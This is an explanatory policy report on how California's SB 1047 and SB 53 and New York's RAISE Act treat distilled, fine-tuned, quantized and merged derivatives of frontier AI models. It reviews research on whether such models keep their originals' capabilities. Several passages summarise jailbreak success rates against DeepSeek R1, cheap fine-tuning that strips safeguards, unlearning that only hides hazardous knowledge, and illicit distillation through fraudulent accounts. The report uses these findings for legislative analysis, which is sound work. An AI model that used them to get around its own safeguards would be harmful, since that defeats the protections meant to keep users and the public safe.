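# Frontier AI laws that reach distilled and derivative models

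## Derived models and the three laws that address them

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the states have taken the lead, with California and New York among the first. Their current laws require a large developer to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and notify a state office of serious incidents. Legislators wanted to exclude weaker models, so each law needs a test for which models it regulates. So far, they have based that test mainly on the amount of computing used in training.

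The test is harder to apply to derived models. A derived model is made by copying an existing model, training it further, shrinking it to fit cheaper hardware, merging it with another, or using its answers to train a smaller one. A frontier law has to specify whether derived models are regulated.

California and New York have taken three approaches to derived models. California's SB 1047 would have covered copies of a regulated model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the California law now in force, adds the computing power used in later training to the total for the original model. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, had a clause on distilled models, which are small models that learn from a larger one. New York replaced the whole text in March 2026 and dropped that clause, although much commentary still describes the old version.

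### Model weights and training compute

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone who has the file of weights can run, copy and change the model without the original developer's help. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download that file.

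Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, divide the work into pre-training and fine-tuning, and point out that the two rely on the same basic operations. They differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. Because the mathematics doesn't mark where training ends and modification begins, a statute that treats them differently has to define the boundary.

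Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as compute, data and size grow. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, sets the minimum capacity of a "computing cluster" at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, but real clusters run well below that speed and take longer.

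The 10^26 threshold entered federal policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers to report on models above it. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above it, while about 20 appeared to exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, stayed under 10^26. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the company has clarified that its count includes reinforcement learning. A compute threshold can therefore miss strong models even before anyone derives other models from them.

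### Ways of deriving a model

The first legal question about a derived model is whether its weights began as the older model's weights. SB 1047 defined derivatives as copies of a regulated model. SB 53 counts changes a developer applies "to a preceding foundation model". Both wordings imply that the old weights carry over into the new model.

**Exact copies** have the same weights as the original and involve no new training. A copy can still gain abilities if someone connects it to a search engine, a database or other software, even though its weights stay the same. SB 1047's term "post-training modification" covered both these additions and the removal of safeguards.

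In **fine-tuning**, the modifier (the person changing a model that someone else trained) continues training the model on a smaller, more specialized set of data. Common aims are to improve the model in one subject, such as mathematics, to make it follow instructions, or to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. The weights change, but the new ones derive directly from the old. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and it took under 10% in three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plot. One popular shortcut leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only alongside them. The adapter itself contains none of the original weights, but the working combination contains all of them.

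In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The resulting model derives from the original in the same way a fine-tuned model does. The original developer has usually done a round of reinforcement learning before release, and anyone who has the weights can do more.

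**Quantization** stores each weight with less precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can be small enough to run on a well-equipped desktop computer. The new weights are rounded versions of the old ones, and the process needs little or no further training.

**Pruning** deletes the weights, or whole layers of them, that contribute least to a model's output. The remaining weights come from the original model, though the modifier often retrains them briefly to repair the damage.

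**Merging** combines two or more models of the same design into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. It takes very little computation compared with a training run. The merged model derives from every model that went into it, so it fits awkwardly under a statute that refers to *the* model from which a derivative comes.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe model expansion, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller trained one. The larger model inherits the smaller one's weights, which they estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.

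**Knowledge distillation.** Distillation differs from all of these in how the new model descends from the original. A smaller model, the student, is trained to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a simple procedure for language models: collect a set of prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train the student on the resulting pairs. An older form uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, so it needs closer access to the teacher. Anyone with standard fine-tuning tools and paid access to the teacher's ordinary commercial interface can use the text-only form, without knowing how the teacher is built.

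The student's weights start either as random numbers or as the weights of some third model. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The resulting model is a derivative of Meta's by descent, although it learned its new behavior from OpenAI's model, which contributed none of its weights. Distillation and descent can also coincide, as when a developer prunes a teacher and then trains the pruned copy on the full teacher's answers. A drafter therefore cannot treat "distilled" and "descended" as mutually exclusive, and a clause aimed at one will sometimes cover the other.

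### The drafting problem

A training compute threshold counts only the compute used to train one model, so the count is too low if the model got much of its ability from another. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a developer who has a model just below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold and bring the developer under the law. If the rule ignores fine-tuning, as Executive Order 14110 arguably did, the developer could use the extra compute to fine-tune the existing model and stay outside the law.

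The gap is wider with distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to a roughly tenfold reduction in computation when a developer reuses an existing model. With the full reduction, a model that would need 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch, five times the American threshold, would need only 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. Counting every operation used to train the student would not bring it over the threshold, because the missing operations went into the teacher. The tenfold figure is rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such reductions, but a much smaller reduction would still bring some models below the threshold.

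Regulating every model derived from a regulated one would be too broad a fix. Popular open-weight models have thousands of public variants on hosting sites such as Hugging Face, including versions fine-tuned to write in a particular language or to summarize medical notes, and quantized copies that a hobbyist can run at home. If a law covered all of them, the hobbyist would have to give the state the same safety plan as the company that built the original. In most cases, this would do little for safety. Pistillo and Villalobos report the general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing abilities and seldom adds much to them, which is why many people see no need to monitor it.

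In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Drafters have to find a feature that identifies the few derived models that matter, such as the amount of added compute, the money spent or the technique used. SB 1047, SB 53 and the first RAISE Act each do this differently.

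### The three laws and their status

The New York act takes up two rows below because its two versions treat derived models in different ways.

| Law | Dates | Treatment of derived models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024; governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Extended duties to copies of a regulated model, including many altered ones | Never became law |
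| California SB 53 | Governor signed it on September 29, 2025 | Adds later training to the original training run and compares the total with 10^26 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first text (S. 6953-B) | Governor signed it on December 19, 2025 | Included models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million | Repealed and replaced |
| New York RAISE Act, replacement (S. 8828) | Governor signed it on March 27, 2026 | Same count as SB 53; no distillation clause | Enacted; duties begin January 1, 2027 |

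The California legislature had passed SB 1047 by August 30, 2024, according to Myrow's radio report *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, last updated that day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he questioned whether cost and number of computations were the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the computation threshold, drops the cost test and mainly requires disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

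New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected to much of it. New York customarily resolves such disputes through a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its text entirely with California's. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California text and kept several New York provisions, but not the distillation clause. The second bill passed the Senate on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of that year's laws.

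On paper, the distillation clause was in force for eight days. The final section of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first text, set it to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, which was March 19, 2026. The replacement moved that date to January 1, 2027, but became law only on March 27. The clause will not come back into force, because under the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828, the repeal takes effect on the same day that the postponed first text would have started. The state's official code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026), already carries the new article with a note that it begins on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, and that Attorney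 General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on November 17.

Some summaries of the act contain errors, so they need checking against the bills. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's alert, lists the $5 million distillation test from the first text beside maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million from the replacement. The first text allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly says that the distillation clause has gone, but wrongly says that the first text, S. 6953-B, included an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections. A stored copy of Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act*, an unofficial edition of the code, still shows the section headings of the repealed version. The quickest check is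 the bill number. S. 6953-B contains the distillation clause, and S. 8828 is the replacement that developers will have to follow.

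## Whether derived models keep the capabilities of their originals

A frontier law needs to cover derived models only if they can do the same kind of harm as the original. That depends on how much of the original's capability they keep, and how many of its safeguards. A derived model that kept the capability but lost the safeguards would be more dangerous than the original, which the law already regulates. Retained capability is easiest to judge in exact copies, which have the same weights and therefore the same abilities, and hardest in distilled models, which may share no weights with the original.

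### How close students come to their teachers

In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025, together with six smaller student models. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it trained the students. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 training examples, averaging about 5,400 tokens (word fragments) each. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other examples covered writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on two or three passes through the whole set, without reinforcement learning.

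| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
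| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-weight student reached 87% to 91% of the teacher's scores with about a twentieth of its weights. Scores fall steeply below 14 billion weights. On the science test, the smallest student scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. That model scored 47.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.6% for the student of the same size. The student therefore learned something from the teacher's answers that it couldn't easily have learned through reinforcement learning alone.

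Distillation was also cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of creating the examples at 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000. It gives no figure for training the students, but this can be estimated with a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Training the student with 32 billion weights on three passes through 4.3 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, one forty-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. This would cost roughly $3,500 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour and a plausible 4 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip. Adding the examples brings the total to about $13,500, far below the $5 million floor in New York's first text. That total excludes what Alibaba had already spent on training the Qwen model.

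R1 was not a frontier model under these laws either. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The case is evidence of what distillation can do, and a model distilled from a regulated model could have a much stronger teacher than R1.

Newer experiments suggest that the student's starting point limits what it can gain. *Solving Without Stopping*, a 2026 study of small models, distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. When the models answered directly, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's average accuracy on three mathematics tests. When the models reasoned at length first, the teacher was much more accurate and the shares fell to 76%, 46% and 34%.

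Those shares overstate the effect of distillation on the largest student, which already had 72% of the teacher's direct-answer accuracy before training. The smallest rose from 8% to 55%. After distillation, a student's accuracy on a single try was always lower than the share of problems it had previously solved at least once in 32 or 48 tries. This held in all 27 combinations of training route, student size and test. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the student had never solved before. Distillation mostly made the students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, with two clear exceptions. On the hardest test, the 4-billion-parameter student with long reasoning went from solving 40% of problems at least once to solving 70%. On a much easier test of school mathematics, the 0.6-billion-parameter student that answered directly went from 74.5% to 94.5%, but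 there it had learned to write its answer down.

A stronger teacher model doesn't always help the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the best teacher was one whose reasoning was advanced but still within the student's reach, not necessarily the one with the highest scores. This makes it harder to turn a very small model into a rival of a frontier model, but it is less of an obstacle for a large open-weight model whose capabilities are already close.

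The cost of distillation is still falling. On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher model to score new answers throughout training. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an offline version that performed as well with 10.6 times fewer GPU-hours on web-search tasks and 11.5 times fewer on mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter teacher. As such methods spread, a fixed dollar threshold will miss more student models.

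### Skills, facts and unintended traits

Someone trying to build a weapon needs both particular facts and the skill to combine them, so it matters which of these a student model learns. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with artificial tasks. The "facts" were random tables of digits, which a model can memorize but can't work out, and the "skill" was solving branching calculations that use those tables. They gave teachers extra facts, extra skill or both, then distilled these teachers into students based on four models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights.

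Student models picked up skills from their teachers much more readily than facts. Students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of calculations with a structure they had never seen, against 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teachers with extra facts recalled only 13.1% of those facts. A test on real material gave a similar result. One teacher could answer 84.6% of questions about events of 2026, but its student answered only 9.6%, slightly below the 11.3% it started with. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

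This is a weak basis for exempting students, though, because the result depends on the training objective. The standard objective mainly penalizes a student for wrong answers it is already likely to give, so it barely penalizes missing a fact the student has never learned. An alternative objective penalizes the student for giving low probability to answers the teacher favors. When Tang and Yang switched to the alternative, recall of new facts rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Ordinary training on a teacher's written answers, the method DeepSeek used, is closer to the alternative.

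*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also found that knowledge can pass through text alone. Student models trained on samples from a teacher model that had been fine-tuned on a science benchmark's material improved more on that benchmark than students of a teacher without the extra training. The effect was strongest when the teacher's output was ordinary language, but some of it remained when the output was only sequences of numbers.

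Traits can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as the one the teacher was given.

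Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models. It therefore matters most when a company trains one of its models on the output of another built on the same base, and much less when an outsider copies a rival's model. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training adapters, which would narrow it further. The traits in these experiments are also mostly harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats, which are very different from capabilities such as writing malware.

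Student models may inherit their teachers' mistakes more readily than their strengths. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students disproportionately copied their teachers' errors, and that random controls often matched or beat the accuracy gains usually credited to distillation. These findings are hard to reconcile with the large gains of R1's students, but they are a reason to test a student directly rather than assume it is a weaker version of its teacher.

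### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Mathematics and coding scores are only a proxy for the harms that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Few public tests compare a student model with its teacher on biological, chemical or cyber tasks, and the nearest evidence is indirect.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading US models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 could still attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

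The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is unknown how much those exchanges contributed to Kimi K3, and the model may trail for other reasons, such as less computing power. If the explanation is right, a distilled model can fall well short of its original on the hardest attacks and still be useful to a criminal. OpenAI also treats copying as a safety problem. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) stresses that protecting a model's exact reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it writes before an answer, is important for cyber safety.

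One reassuring result for fine-tuning comes from OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). The company fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level for biological risk. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product. The model also started behind the frontier, so the result may not apply to fine-tuned copies of frontier models.

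### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

Distillation can also make a model safer. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, but the usual methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a student model would inherit the hidden knowledge.

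Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean using three standard methods. They then trained a student of the same design, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model, and measured how quickly each model regained Korean when trained on Korean text. The suppressed model recovered quickly. The student was much slower, and in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. An arithmetic version of the experiment, with multiplication and division as the suppressed skills, gave similar results.

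A second experiment is relevant to the legal distinction between descent and distillation. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never learned Korean, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, but a student that started from random weights and received the same training did not learn it quickly. A model that descends from another can therefore keep abilities that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, while a student that starts from random weights learns mainly what its teacher's outputs show.

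The result also held for hazardous knowledge, though less cleanly. Lee and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemma-2-2B and a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. They suppressed that knowledge, partly damaged the model's weights and then repaired them by distillation. This made the knowledge harder to restore, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. They suspect too little training caused the drop, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

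This protection applies only if the teacher's developer suppresses the dangerous knowledge before anyone distills the model, and the student starts from fresh or damaged weights. R1's students started from complete Qwen and Llama models, so they could keep whatever knowledge those models already contained.

### What happens to safeguards

Some safeguards are outside the weights, so even an exact copy of the weights lacks them. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions by itself, and to 8.5% with the company's separate risk control system switched on. When the testers added jailbreaks, instructions written to get around a model's safeguards, the figures were 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to build a replacement for that system or run the model without one.

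Other safeguards come from training, and a student doesn't automatically receive them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek put R1 through a round of reinforcement learning that used 106,000 prompts labeled for safety, but documents no such training for the students.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with versions of Qwen and Llama tuned to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four students scored 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points below the comparison models, and two scored higher. On questions that a model ought to refuse, the share of harmful answers fell for four students and rose slightly, from zero, for the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation harms safety, but their comparison is flawed because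 DeepSeek built five of the six students from versions without that tuning. Some of the apparent loss may be safety training that the students' base models never had.

They also found a remedy that takes relatively little training. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety material with reasoning problems raised accuracy on the multiple-choice test by 10.7%, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. Training students to copy a teacher's safe answers is less dependable. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried this with R1 as the teacher, and the students still produced harmful responses. Their copied reasoning sometimes failed to identify a request as harmful, or added dangerous details before a refusal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini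 as the teacher. Only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts against it succeeded, yet its students became less safe than they were before distillation.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping illicit distillation, but these experiments mostly support its claim. Safeguards are also fragile in models that descend directly from the original. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can often undo them cheaply.

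### Quantization and pruning

Quantization keeps most of a model's capability, but its effect on refusals is less predictable. According to earlier research summarized in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantizing a model usually weakens its safety behavior but can also make it refuse more often. Moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that the small errors from rounding the weights may be enough to degrade safety behavior, even if no one intends it. Someone who checks only that a quantized model still answers well could miss this degradation, as the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) suggests.

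Pruning appears to do more damage than quantization. Hong and colleagues, who reported the 4-bit finding in 2024, also reported that removing half of a model's weights significantly reduced its trustworthiness. A pruned model also loses some capability unless the modifier retrains it, so its capabilities are harder to predict than those of a quantized model.

### Which derived models plausibly carry the original's risk

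The case for covering derived models is strongest for exact copies and 4-bit versions, which keep nearly all of the original's capability whatever its size, cost almost nothing to make, and lack any safeguards that ran outside the weights. The case is next strongest for fine-tuned versions. They usually start with everything the original could do, including abilities that its developer had hidden but not removed, and a modifier can weaken their safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

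The evidence supports concern about larger students. R1's students with about 14 billion weights or more came close to their teacher, at a cost of between $10,000 and $20,000 including the examples. Students below about 2 billion weights fell far behind on hard problems in DeepSeek's results and the 2026 experiments with Qwen3. Those sizes are specific to the models tested, and better teachers and base models could lower them. The evidence on dangerous capabilities is also too thin to show that a large student of a frontier model would be as dangerous as its teacher. Covering such students is a reasonable precaution, but a drafter can't identify them by cost alone, because fine-tuning the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on an equal amount of harmless text, such as medical notes, would take the same $3,500 of computing.

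## Defining derivatives by descent: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 treated a model as a derivative only if it began as a copy of a regulated model. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and the Assembly revised the definition repeatedly in 2024, mainly to settle how much fine-tuning turns someone else's model into the modifier's own. The final wording handles most kinds of copying well, but read literally, it excludes cheaply fine-tuned copies, and it misses most distilled models. Other drafters could easily repeat both weaknesses.

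### The final text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as enrolled, defined two classes of model. The first, the "covered model", was either a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute. The developer estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of the work, so a company that owned its chips had to price them as if it had rented them.

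SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency change both compute figures by regulation from January 1, 2027, but not the dollar figures. If the agency adopted no regulation, the original compute figures would have stayed in effect.

The second class was the "covered model derivative". It had four members:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model
2. a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
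3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
4. a copy combined with other software.

The two classes determined who was responsible for a model. Anyone whose fine-tuning produced a new covered model became its developer and took on all the duties that came with that role. The original developer's duties continued to cover derivatives of its model.

Two more definitions determined how the bill classified common techniques. Fine-tuning meant "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". A post-training modification was any change to the model's capabilities, including through fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, or integration into other software.

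Quantization rounds the weights without using new data, so it isn't fine-tuning, and a quantized copy would normally count as a copy with other modifications. This is somewhat uncertain, because a modification had to change the model's capabilities and good quantization barely changes them. The same applies to a pruned copy until the modifier retrains it, because retraining is fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is probably fine-tuning too, provided the model's own graded attempts count as "additional data".

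Merging a covered model with another model, for example by averaging the two, would have produced a derivative under the clause on other software, because the bill elsewhere refers to a covered model combined with "other software, including other models".

Adapters are harder to classify. A modifier could say that an adapter and the untouched original are a copy combined with other software, which counted as a derivative regardless of cost. But an adapter also consists of trained weights, so making one looks like fine-tuning, where the compute and cost limits applied. Modifiers often merge a finished adapter into the original weights, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes it much harder to argue that the model is a copy plus separate software. A drafter can avoid the problem by stating that fine-tuning includes training weights added to the model.

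### How the wording changed in 2024

The main changes came in June and August.

| Text | Regulated models | Treatment of a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to expect similar performance | A "derivative model", however much fine-tuning it had |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | A "derivative model" unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's compute |
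| Committee text, June 18 | As on June 5, plus any covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A "covered model derivative" up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and a new covered model from there |
| August 22 and enrolled | As on June 18, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | A "covered model derivative" up to 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million |

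According to DLA Piper (2024), SB 1047 as introduced in February regulated a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if it performed about as well as a state-of-the-art foundation model. The April 8 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a derivative model as one derived from another, including modified and unmodified copies and combinations with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model.

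At that stage the term worked as an exemption, because most duties fell on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model". That developer also had to guard against misuse of derivatives and, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) explains, set reasonable requirements for the people who made them. Those people had almost no duties to the state themselves. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an early commentary, pointed out that most open models were derivatives and so carried no requirements of their own. Meta, for example, would be responsible for the safety of a model built on the largest version of Llama 3.

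The definition set no upper limit on further training. If a company trained a covered open-weight model further with ten times the original compute, the result would still count as a modified copy, and the original developer would still be responsible for it.

Under the California Legislature's amended text of June 5, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute "used to train the original model". For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold was 5 × 10^25. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this a big and welcome fix, because the earlier wording could have made a company that released its weights liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. He also wanted the bill to state that fine-tuning included extra training in the style of pretraining.

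A modifier can apply a percentage threshold only if they know the original model's training compute, which developers often keep secret. The June 5 text therefore required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the threshold.

The text also left a gap for heavily fine-tuned models. They no longer counted as derivatives, but they were covered models only if they met the ordinary test of more than 10^26 operations. The text did not specify whether the original developer's operations counted toward that total.

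The same amendment removed the equivalent-performance test, under which the bill also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on common benchmarks. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports the objection that this test would gradually bring in smaller models as the technology improved. Wiener replaced it with the $100 million cost requirement, so the bill covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million.

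Mowshowitz objected that falling prices would now weaken the bill every year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had roughly estimated the price of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, a model would cost more than $100 million only if it used more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have determined which models the bill covered.

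For derived models, removing the performance test took away more coverage than the 25% threshold added. The test was the only part of the bill that could have covered a strong model regardless of its origin. Its wording still referred to the amount of compute, so a developer could have argued that it excluded a student model trained with modest compute and an excellent teacher. But the regulator could at least have argued for including such a model.

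The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a "derivative model" loophole. Copies were exempt from most of the requirements even when the original developer owned them, so a company could train a covered model, copy it onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. For its June 18 hearing, the committee rewrote the definitions, replacing "derivative model" with "covered model derivative", and made developers responsible for derivatives as well as originals.

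It also replaced the percentage with a fixed number. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a new covered model, which closed the gap for models above the threshold. Modifiers could now measure their own fine-tuning without information about the original model's training, and the committee deleted the duty to provide it.

A fixed threshold has the disadvantage of ignoring how much compute went into the original model. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. The 25% rule would have set the threshold for that larger model at 2.5 × 10^26. Under the fixed threshold, someone who added 3% more compute to such a model would have become solely responsible for a new covered model, even though nearly all of its ability came from the original developer.

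The committee worried that the threshold was too high. The original developer had to guarantee that a model would stay safe through additional training of almost a third the original amount, and the committee wrote in its analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible." It compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated the examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million of the training data. The comparison shows that compute is a poor measure of how much a modifier has changed a model's behavior, but it doesn't show where the threshold should have been, because a change in behavior isn't necessarily dangerous. The committee's solution was to let a state regulator revise the compute figures from 2027.

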